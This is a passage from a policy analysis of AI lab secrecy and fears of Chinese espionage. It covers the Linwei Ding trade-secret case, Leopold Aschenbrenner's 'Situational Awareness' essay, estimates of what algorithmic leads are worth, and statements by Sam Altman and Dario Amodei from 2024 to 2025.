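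In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found insufficient evidence that Ding, during the uploads of 2022 and 2023, had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China build computing infrastructure at the international level, but he did so in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

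The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The recommended range was zero to six months, and the legal maximum was ten years per count. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

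The case is good evidence that insiders are a danger, but weaker evidence of a campaign by the Chinese state. Ding looks most like an industrial spy, a type of attacker that Anthropic had classed as non-state at ASL-3. A lab that cites the case as proof of state espionage is relying on charges that failed. His theft could still have harmed the United States, because China would have gained computing capacity if Zhisuan had succeeded, whatever Ding intended. A government worried about its lead may reasonably care more about that result than about his motive.

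The Ding case is weaker evidence of whether the labs kept their promises of July 2023. Ding had finished uploading before the companies made them, and the promises covered model weights, not the designs he took. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury still convicted him. If the lawyers were right about access, a need-to-know rule like the one Anthropic planned for its training methods might have limited what he could copy.

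Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

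## The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" and the case for guarding algorithmic secrets

In 2023 the labs publicly promised to protect their models from theft, but did not say that they feared China. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about China in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that American labs were about to build the most powerful weapon in history, and were so careless that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could easily steal it. For the time being, he worried more about the labs' unpublished methods than about their model weights.

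Aschenbrenner wrote as a former employee, so his essay does not show what reasons any lab gave for its secrecy. But he had just spent a year at OpenAI, and he explained the national-security rationale more fully than any lab had.

### Aschenbrenner, his dismissal and his fund

Aschenbrenner, who is from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. He worked for the charity of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. The next year he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which Sutskever helped to lead. The team studied how people might control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

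OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was one person with knowledge of the matter, and they could not establish what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast in June. In an internal memo, he had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he received a formal warning after taking these concerns to the board, and that OpenAI later told him they were a reason for his dismissal. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures that he had shown to three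 outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at the company.

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed many of his claims about its security. Outsiders cannot tell which account of the motive is right, but OpenAI did not deny that he had raised the concerns. So by early 2024 at least one employee was telling OpenAI's board to protect the company's methods from foreign thieves, while its public reasons for withholding GPT-4's details were still competition and safety.

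Around the time of the essay, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invested in companies likely to profit from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers. It gained a reported 270% in the first five months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, reports that the fund had borrowed to buy shares and had to sell most of its public holdings to a larger rival, Citadel, when AI stocks fell in July. In November it still managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

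The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in persuading people that AI will soon transform the economy. He has less to gain financially from arguing for tighter security, because the measures he wants would cost the labs money and slow them down.

### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

The chapter on security, "Lock Down the Labs", depends on six claims, some of which Aschenbrenner defends elsewhere in the essay:

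1. Labs may build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. AI systems that do AI research themselves could then quickly produce superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.
2. Even a few months' lead in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage.
3. China can close the gap by stealing either of two assets, the model weights or the algorithmic secrets.
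4. Labs are working out the methods for AGI now, so they must protect these methods years before they have AGI weights to protect.
5. The labs' present security could not stop a determined intelligence service.
6. Competition discourages each lab from fixing this alone, so the government must help.

Most of the promises of 2023 concerned weights. Aschenbrenner thought stolen weights mattered little for the moment, because GPT-4 would not do much for the CCP "without the underlying recipe". His worst case was the theft, some years later, of the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could immediately put copies of it to work and erase the American lead, and both countries would then race ahead without safety precautions. He still wanted the labs to start securing weights at once, because suitably protected data centres would take years to develop.

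Aschenbrenner thought protecting methods was more urgent because he expected labs to run short of text to train on. They were already looking for ways around this "data wall", such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and synthetic data, which models generate themselves. He expected these methods to be as important as the invention of large language models, and thought China would be stuck without them. He predicted that the labs would make the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months and soon leak them.

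This shift in emphasis from weights to methods also changes the rationale for secrecy. Aschenbrenner's case for guarding weights includes both rivalry and misuse, since he warns that terrorists and rogue states might steal a model and bypass its safeguards. His case for guarding algorithmic secrets is almost entirely about China catching up, because stolen methods mostly help a rival that already has chips and engineers.

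Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to stop leaks, not to publish less. He took it as given that "the leading labs have stopped publishing their advances". In a footnote he joked that the labs did not share their advances with American researchers but did share them with Chinese ones. If the joke were literally true, it would also be a reason to start publishing again, since secrecy that fails only against China puts American academics at a disadvantage for no benefit. Aschenbrenner thought the leaks could be stopped, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know the important details of any one breakthrough.

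Aschenbrenner's evidence that the secrets were leaking is uneven. He describes thousands of employees with access to them, almost no background checks, loose talk at San Francisco parties and screens visible through office windows. He had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini models. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Most of this is hearsay or, in Andreessen's case, openly a guess. Aschenbrenner's firmest evidence is the arrest of Linwei Ding, whose espionage convictions a judge later threw out, and Google DeepMind's safety framework. By his account, the company rated its security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 would give some chance of stopping theft by the most capable states.

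Goldman reports that two people said they had overheard Aschenbrenner tell Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. The story resembles Aschenbrenner's own complaint about parties. Both men denied it through representatives.

### Why a lab would neglect security the country needs

If tighter security slows a lab's research by 10%, the lab may lose customers to an American competitor with looser security. But if that security keeps the lab's secrets out of China, every other American lab benefits too, as does the military. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest ruin something they share. All the labs would be better off if each accepted the slowdown, but none wants to go first.

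*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a similar explanation from a former OpenAI researcher. He guessed that OpenAI's leaders knew China had probably penetrated the company but did not care. He thought the government would at most punish them lightly for bad security, whereas they would lose their power if they fell behind. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

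But companies also have selfish reasons to keep secrets, as Aschenbrenner's own example shows. An employee at a trading firm such as Jane Street could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms stay profitable because they guard what they know. AI labs could do the same out of self-interest. The commons problem concerns the harm from a theft that falls on others rather than on the lab. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to hide a method from Anthropic, and perhaps from a Chinese company that competes for its customers, but hardly any to pay for defences against special forces.

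"Situational Awareness" complicates the simple view that labs exaggerate the Chinese threat to excuse commercial secrecy. Aschenbrenner argues that commercial rivalry led the labs to neglect the security that a real fear of China would require. A lab that says it fears China can therefore support the claim by adopting security measures that its business would not justify.

He proposed measures in two stages. The labs could immediately adopt the habits of secretive hedge funds and protect their methods as well as Google protects customer data. That might stop ordinary industrial espionage. To withstand a full Chinese effort, he thought they would need:

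- data centres cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, including those that only run finished models
- researchers who work in the secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, with security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- encryption built into the chips, and close checks on every hardware supplier
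- regular test attacks by the National Security Agency.

Several of these come from RAND's report on weight security, which he called the best public resource. He also cited an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even if private companies made an all-out effort to protect AGI weights, China could probably still steal them if stealing them were its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.

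Aschenbrenner is less convincing on whether security is worth the slowdown it causes. He says it is better to keep 90% of America's speed than to keep none of its lead, but the 10% slowdown is only an illustration, and the comparison assumes that leaks pass on everything and security stops them all. It also leaves out what Chinese labs discover for themselves. Suppose they progress 70% as fast as American labs without stealing anything. The American lead then grows each year by 30% of a year's American progress. If security slows American labs by 10%, the lead grows by only 20%, a third less. The measures would still be worthwhile if they prevented large leaks, but not if they prevented only small ones.

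### What a lead in methods is worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods improve training efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth 10 times as much computing power, and a four-year lead 100 times. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and said this lead could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

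He compared this with US export controls on chips, which he thought raised the cost of computing for Chinese labs by perhaps a factor of three. If both estimates are right, a lead of slightly less than a year in methods matters as much as the chip controls. The government was accepting heavy costs to American investors for those controls while, in his view, the labs leaked an equivalent advantage every year. The two handicaps also multiply, so a Chinese lab with a third of the computing power and methods two years out of date would be at a thirtyfold disadvantage.

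Aschenbrenner's rate of progress is plausible because it is close to the nearly threefold yearly gain reported in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models". His assumption of a lead of several years is weaker.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

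| Lead | Equivalent in computing power, at Aschenbrenner's rate |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 11 to 12 months | 3 times, his estimate for chip controls |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

The estimates in "Situational Awareness" imply that, with a four-month lead, algorithmic secrets are worth about half as much as chip controls and far less than a tenfold increase in computing power.

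Even 1.5 may be too high, because a model can lag for reasons other than inferior methods. Aschenbrenner thought that growth in computing power contributed about as much to progress as better methods. On that assumption, the frontier advances tenfold a year, and a four-month lag is a total factor of about 2.2. If a Chinese lab has a third of the computing power, the chip shortage more than explains the lag, and there would be no lead in methods to protect.

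However, the open-weight lag is only a proxy for the lead he meant. Some open-weight models come from American companies, and Chinese companies may keep their best models closed. Labs also hold finished models back for months before release, so the public record can understate their lead. Most importantly, Aschenbrenner was estimating how far ahead American labs would be if they kept their secrets, and he predicted they would not. He would expect a short lag after large leaks, but the lag would also be short if competent engineers elsewhere found the same methods themselves, so its length does not show which happened.

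### The analogy with nuclear fission

Aschenbrenner supports his case with a story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission so that Nazi Germany would not learn from them. Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi had new measurements suggesting that graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many, and so would be suitable for a reactor. When Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, Fermi lost his temper but eventually gave in.

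In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The Germans chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that Bothe's colleagues could have caught the error if Fermi had published his own results, and that the choice of heavy water doomed the German bomb.

Some historians dispute the last step. Mark Walker, who has written extensively about the German project, says that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified impurities in graphite as the problem, but that army officials still preferred heavy water because sufficiently pure graphite would have been too expensive. Walker attributes the project's failure largely to its low priority. In 1942 the army judged that nuclear weapons would not decide the war, and Germany never made an industrial effort comparable to America's.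 If he is right, Fermi's paper might have saved the Germans some time but probably would not have given them a bomb.

The episode is still a reasonable example of why secrecy can be worth trying. Szilard could not know in 1940 what Germany would do with the result, and withholding it had few drawbacks. But the episode is poor evidence that one secret can decide a race, because Germany never made an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb.

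Szilard's story also fits Aschenbrenner's complaint badly. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing, and by Aschenbrenner's account the AI labs had already done that. The later Manhattan Project is the closer comparison for leaks. It had guards, clearances and isolated sites, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Fuchs's case supports Aschenbrenner's warning about spies but weakens his hope that a government project could keep them out.

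### Objections and replies

Two months after the essay appeared, Trent Kannegieter (2024) criticised its timetable in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare. He argued that "AGI by 2027" assumed, without enough evidence, that GPT-4 was as clever as a bright high-school pupil, that models could reason, and that researchers would overcome the shortage of data and stop models from inventing facts. He thought leaders who believed they had three years to win an existential contest could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and excluding foreign researchers. With another decade, in his view, they could work on safety and build trust between governments.

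Some of his evidence is out of date. He cited a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. This removes one of his better reasons for thinking that models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, though it does not prove that AGI will arrive in 2027.

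The case for guarding methods depends less on when AGI arrives than either man suggests. A method that saves two-thirds of a training budget is worth stealing whether AGI is three years away or thirty. The date matters much more for the most burdensome measures, because few people would confine researchers to windowless secure rooms for decades to protect a commercial advantage.

The two years covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks ended in June 2026. No public case has shown that China obtained a decisive AGI breakthrough from an American lab in that time. This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because labs may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it. The same difficulty made his prediction nearly impossible to refute, which should make readers more cautious about similar ones.

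A second objection is that rivals would soon discover the secrets themselves. Aschenbrenner was right in June 2024 that reinforcement learning would matter. That September, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months later. An open model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. The launch of o1 showed rivals that the approach worked, even though OpenAI kept the details secret. A company that sells its model cannot avoid revealing this, a problem Fermi did not face because he had no product on the market.

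One reply is that R1 did not fully catch up, according to the same analysis, and OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, so the case is not clear evidence of independent discovery. Another is that a four-month delay still has some value if a lab keeps finding new methods, because its rivals stay four months behind. But that advantage stays at about 1.5 times the computing power, and a lab would need secrets that last two years to reach ten times.

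Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked. He thinks China may be able to build data centres and power plants faster, so it might win if it had the same methods. He also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while one or two months would not. This is his best reply to safety researchers who dislike his nationalism, because it gives them their own reason to want better security. The argument works only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. By his own account, the labs put speed before security when the two conflict, and it is not obvious that they would treat safety differently.

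Others feared that the essay would help cause the race it described. A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried that officials who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them.

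Aschenbrenner strengthens this objection by conceding that the CCP "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning not yet convinced that AGI is near and decisive. If China is not yet racing, a loud American campaign to beat it could persuade Chinese leaders to start. He would reply that they will decide to race anyway as models improve, and that it is better to secure the labs before then.

His security proposals are also less provocative than the rest of his programme. Tighter security at American labs does not threaten China the way a declared sprint to superintelligence would, and it might slow the labs down. A reader could reasonably accept the proposals in "Lock Down the Labs" while rejecting the race to superintelligence.

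### What the essay influenced

Goldman reports that policymakers and national-security officials passed the essay around. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter and an adviser in his first White House, praised it on social media. Her post shows that the argument had reached people close to the next president within months, but not that it changed a policy.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal that sounds much like Aschenbrenner's. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The recommendation does not mention Aschenbrenner or his essay.

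The idea's origin is difficult to trace because the commission hardly argued for it. Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, found that the nearly 800-page annual report mentioned AGI only in sections recommending that America race to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found no evidence for this in the report. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, complained that the commission had not justified its most radical recommendation. Axios (2025) linked the proposal to a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, which existed well before June 2024.

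The resemblance is also only partial, because the recommendation is about money and speed. The commission addressed espionage elsewhere, proposing to deny China-based investors board seats and inside information at American technology start-ups, but it did not ask AI labs to guard their methods. Aschenbrenner may well have made a Manhattan Project for AI easier to propose, but on this evidence he did not persuade the commission that algorithmic secrets were the most important thing to protect.

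In an April 2025 report, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI call Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay an "influential manifesto" and link to Ivanka Trump's post about it. They credit him with bringing the idea of a government superintelligence project into the mainstream. They share his view that the labs' poor security could hand America's lead to China, and claim that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

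Yet the Harrises did not get their concern about security from Aschenbrenner. They had worked on AI and national security since 2020, and between 2022 and early 2024 they interviewed lab employees, some of whom said that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Aschenbrenner makes almost the same joke at the start of his chapter. He and the Harrises were probably drawing on the same talk inside the labs, so their report is not fully independent support for his claims, particularly as many of its sources are anonymous.

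Two other well-known works of spring 2025 resemble the essay in places. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that superintelligence could decide the balance of power and that labs should protect their weights. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project because they expect China to respond with sabotage. In "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies routinely collect algorithmic secrets and then steal the weights of America's best model. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, so he could have picked up these ideas there. The similarities alone do not show that either work took its ideas from the essay.

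An unnamed AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. The memo to OpenAI's board and the Harrises' interviews fit this description. If it is accurate, people at the labs were already worried about Chinese theft when their employers publicly gave competition and misuse as their reasons for secrecy. The later change in the labs' language would then look more like executives becoming willing to voice an old fear in public than like a new fear.

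## What lab executives wrote about China, July 2024 to spring 2025

The month after Aschenbrenner published his essay, Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the United States had to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case that October. Unlike Aschenbrenner, both men spoke for frontier labs, but they wrote mostly about chips, power plants and alliances and said little about why a lab should withhold anything.

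### Altman's four requests

In "Who will control the future of AI?", published on 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, with "no third option". Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* that Altman cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Altman expected that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over user data, and would spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons.

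He wanted government and industry to do four things, which Axios (2024) quotes at length:

- improve security, so that hackers cannot steal "key intellectual property such as model weights and AI training data"
- build many more data centres and power plants
- set clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad
- create international institutions for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

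The first request is about theft, and the third touches on it. Ma summarises the purpose of the security measures as keeping the US-led coalition ahead. That purpose goes beyond the White House commitments of 2023, in which OpenAI promised to protect unreleased weights but did not say a rival state might gain from them. Altman also gave a new reason for protecting training data. In 2023 Sutskever had called it technology that OpenAI kept from competitors, but Altman listed it among the things democracies had to protect.

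Altman wrote of "hackers" without saying they were Chinese, though the rest of the article suggests that Chinese hackers worried him most. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, who had warned of Chinese theft in 2023, to its board's safety and security committee.

Business Insider quotes Altman as saying that making open-source models readily available to developers abroad "will further bolster our advantage". OpenAI was not doing this itself at the time; according to Fortune (2025), it had released no open model since GPT-2. In his article, Altman thus uses rivalry with authoritarian states as a reason both to guard some models and to give others away, without explaining how a lab should decide which.

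The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* called Altman's worries reasonable but said his proposals read like a wish list for his company's profits. That criticism is fair, since OpenAI would benefit from more power plants and from sharing the cost of security with the government even if China had no AI industry. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to require safe AI, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought he had not addressed the full problem.

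### OpenAI's statement of October 2024

On 24 October, the day the White House released a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI published *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security* (2024). OpenAI agreed that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centres, and said democracies should continue to lead in AI. It did not name China or mention theft, publication or secrecy, so the statement gives no reason for withholding anything.

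OpenAI's statement was mainly about customers. The company described its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and with the US Agency for International Development, and hoped to do more with the national laboratories. A week earlier, Lazzaro (2024) had reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that the company increasingly wanted to sell to the armed forces. The misuse argument remains in the statement as a limit on what customers may do. OpenAI's policies prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

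OpenAI later used Altman's idea of a coalition in OpenAI for Countries, a programme for foreign governments that also made the coalition a market for OpenAI's products. In its security paper for the programme, OpenAI lists three principles: to extend its technological lead, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

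### Amodei's coalition and the chips it depended on

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, is about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases. But he also proposed that a coalition of democracies use its lead in AI to win over other countries. He called this an "entente" strategy, after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. The coalition would isolate "our worst adversaries" until their better option was to "give up competing with democracies" and accept a share of the benefits. An article in the Journal of Political Risk, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes the passage.

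The essay's plan depended on locking down the supply chain, a phrase most readers would take to mean chips. Four months later Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that he had also meant semiconductor equipment and security at the labs. So the plan included preventing theft, though readers of the essay could easily miss that.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei returned to the subject in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. Only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, unless China could also get the chips. In that case, he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. In his view, only "well-enforced export controls" could keep millions of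 chips out of China.

The essay is about what the government should keep from China. Amodei did not ask for secrecy about methods, but he explained why they matter. Every frontier lab regularly finds what he called compute multipliers, which give the same result with less computing. Most reduce the computing needed by a factor of around 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's published efficiency improvements soon. American papers would presumably help Chinese labs in the same way, but he did not make that point.

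He was also fairly open about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He wrote that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, without help from any larger model. He would not give the exact cost and did not say why. He took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models.

Chips remained his main subject. In January 2026, when the US government was about to let Nvidia sell a better chip to China, he compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

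### Secrets that fit in a few lines of code

Amodei said more about secrecy in two conversations in early 2025 than in either essay. In February, Schneider (2025) asked him on *ChinaTalk* about governments and open models. Amodei answered that he did not want the Chinese to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or by release, but that a weaker model did not concern him either way. He was giving China as a reason for not publishing weights, but only for models above a level of capability that he did not specify.

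The following month, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that China is known for large-scale industrial espionage, and that among the labs' algorithmic secrets "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. He wanted more help from the US government, which Anthropic had also just requested in a filing.

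The figure is plausible for large training runs. If a run would otherwise cost $1 billion, even a multiplier of 1.2 saves about $167 million. No secret could have saved $100 million on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost less than that, so Amodei was presumably thinking of bigger models or of savings over many runs. The secrets' small size matters as much as their value, because an employee can memorise a few lines of code, while a lab can watch for someone copying an enormous file of weights.

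This remark links China to secrecy about methods more directly than any other executive remark from this period. Even so, Amodei did not give China as the reason Anthropic doesn't publish its methods. He took the secrecy for granted and asked for help in defending it. He also valued the secrets in dollars, and an American competitor who stole them would save as much as a Chinese one. The remark therefore fits the commercial rationale almost as well as the national-security one.

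His other comments that evening show that the secrecy was selective. He said Anthropic had published all its work on looking inside models to see why they behave as they do, so that others could benefit. But he predicted only "without being too specific" that labs would soon extend the new reasoning methods beyond mathematics and programming.

### The argument that a lead buys time

Amodei had to explain to Schneider why he wanted to win an AI race that worried him. His answer is the best case a lab executive made for treating American methods and weights as national secrets, although he used it mainly to defend export controls.

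Amodei argued that if the United States and China were level in AI, neither would stop to make its systems safe, because AI has so much economic and military value and the other country would overtake it. Congress could solve this problem among American companies by passing a law that slows them all equally, but no such law could bind China. The United States would therefore have time for caution only if it had a lead. With a two-year lead, Amodei suggested, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

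Theft of a model shortens the lead, which Amodei thought could be two years at most. He thought it would be "quite challenging" to keep state hackers away from the best models for that long. He hoped for help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, as they got better at cybersecurity. He thought a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to use it to build the next one.

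His own estimates can be used to work out roughly how much time a leaked method could save the lab that obtains it. He guessed that the cost of a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year through better methods and hardware, and he told the Council that spending was growing about tenfold a year. A lab that benefits from both trends increases its effective computing power about 40-fold a year. If a lab's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a stolen method that multiplies that power by m saves the lab log m / log g years.

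| Stolen multiplier | Time saved by a lab that cannot increase its spending (g = 4) | Time saved by a lab whose spending grows tenfold a year (g = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 7 to 8 months |

On these figures, one twofold improvement could save six months for a Chinese lab that is short of chips, the same length of time as the safety work in Amodei's example. Stolen methods also save more time for a lab that cannot buy more chips, so successful export controls make it more important to protect methods. The calculation assumes that the Chinese lab would not have found the improvement itself, which is often doubtful.

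The weakest part of the argument is the size of the lead. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. If America spent six months of that lead on safety, it would have one to four months left. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of four months for open models since January 2026, which is shorter than the six months needed. The labs' unreleased models may be further ahead, but Amodei was only hoping for a two-year lead when he described it, and he said the plan might be futile.

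Amodei applied the same reasoning in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay on research that looks inside models. He feared that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful before anyone understood how it worked, and he presented export controls as a "security buffer" that would give researchers more time.

### The reply that racing talk uses up the time

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against a race to superintelligence, called the coalition plan "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He noted that some of the plan's supporters privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

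Amodei wrote publicly that America and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay objected that talk of a race helps to cause one, and the same objection could also be made to Amodei's language.

Amodei told Schneider that opponents of AI legislation argued that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". But if politicians accept it whenever someone proposes a safety law, America will never use its six-month lead to slow down. The more often executives say that the country must not lose, the harder it becomes for anyone to say that the lead is now big enough.

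Amodei answered that a country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He admitted that speeding up leaves less time for care, and preferred export controls because they avoid much of this problem. Good security also avoids much of it, so the objection about racing is no stronger against guarding methods here than it was against Aschenbrenner's security proposals.

Amodei also tried to make the plan less threatening. He said the aim was not simply to "crush our adversaries", and he wanted to rent American models to China for work such as drug development while blocking military uses. He would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, reviewed one of his later essays and objected that he divided the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm a dangerous American government.

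There is little evidence of how Chinese leaders reacted to any of this. China had set its goal for 2030 before either executive wrote, so the executives did not start the race, though they may have intensified it. Amodei had heard that American officials found little Chinese interest in talks about AI safety, but he had not taken part himself. He thought both governments would slow down only if someone produced convincing evidence that AI threatened everyone. Supporters of a slowdown could reasonably reply that America had not yet made a serious offer.

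### What the two men had said in 2023

Altman mainly changed his emphasis. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that "society as a whole" and "governments as a whole" should create the data for teaching AI human values, according to The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society. By July 2024 he wanted the United States and its allies to decide. He kept his earlier idea of an international agency but placed it inside an American-led coalition. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the argument as not new and only his requests as more detailed.

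The bigger change was in whom Altman feared. In its 2023 papers, OpenAI worried about amateurs misusing chemicals and about competing labs. In the article, Altman warned about "nations or movements that don't share our values". He still feared misuse of AI, including cyberattacks, but as a consequence of these rivals taking the lead.

Amodei still treated misuse as a separate danger. At the Council he said that a model might soon let an unskilled person do things with biological weapons that then required a doctorate in virology, and that the number of people capable of such destruction could rise from tens of thousands to tens of millions. His remedy, having models refuse such requests and protecting the models from theft, was almost unchanged from Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy. He also told Schneider that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests for dangerous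 biological information, because it blocked none of it. He did not think models were yet dangerous in this way.

Amodei did change Anthropic's position on speed. In March 2023 the company said it generally withheld its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. In February 2025 he said that America would need "some amount of acceleration" to stay ahead. Anthropic could keep its methods secret for either reason, but the first applies to all readers and the second only to those in China and other rival states.

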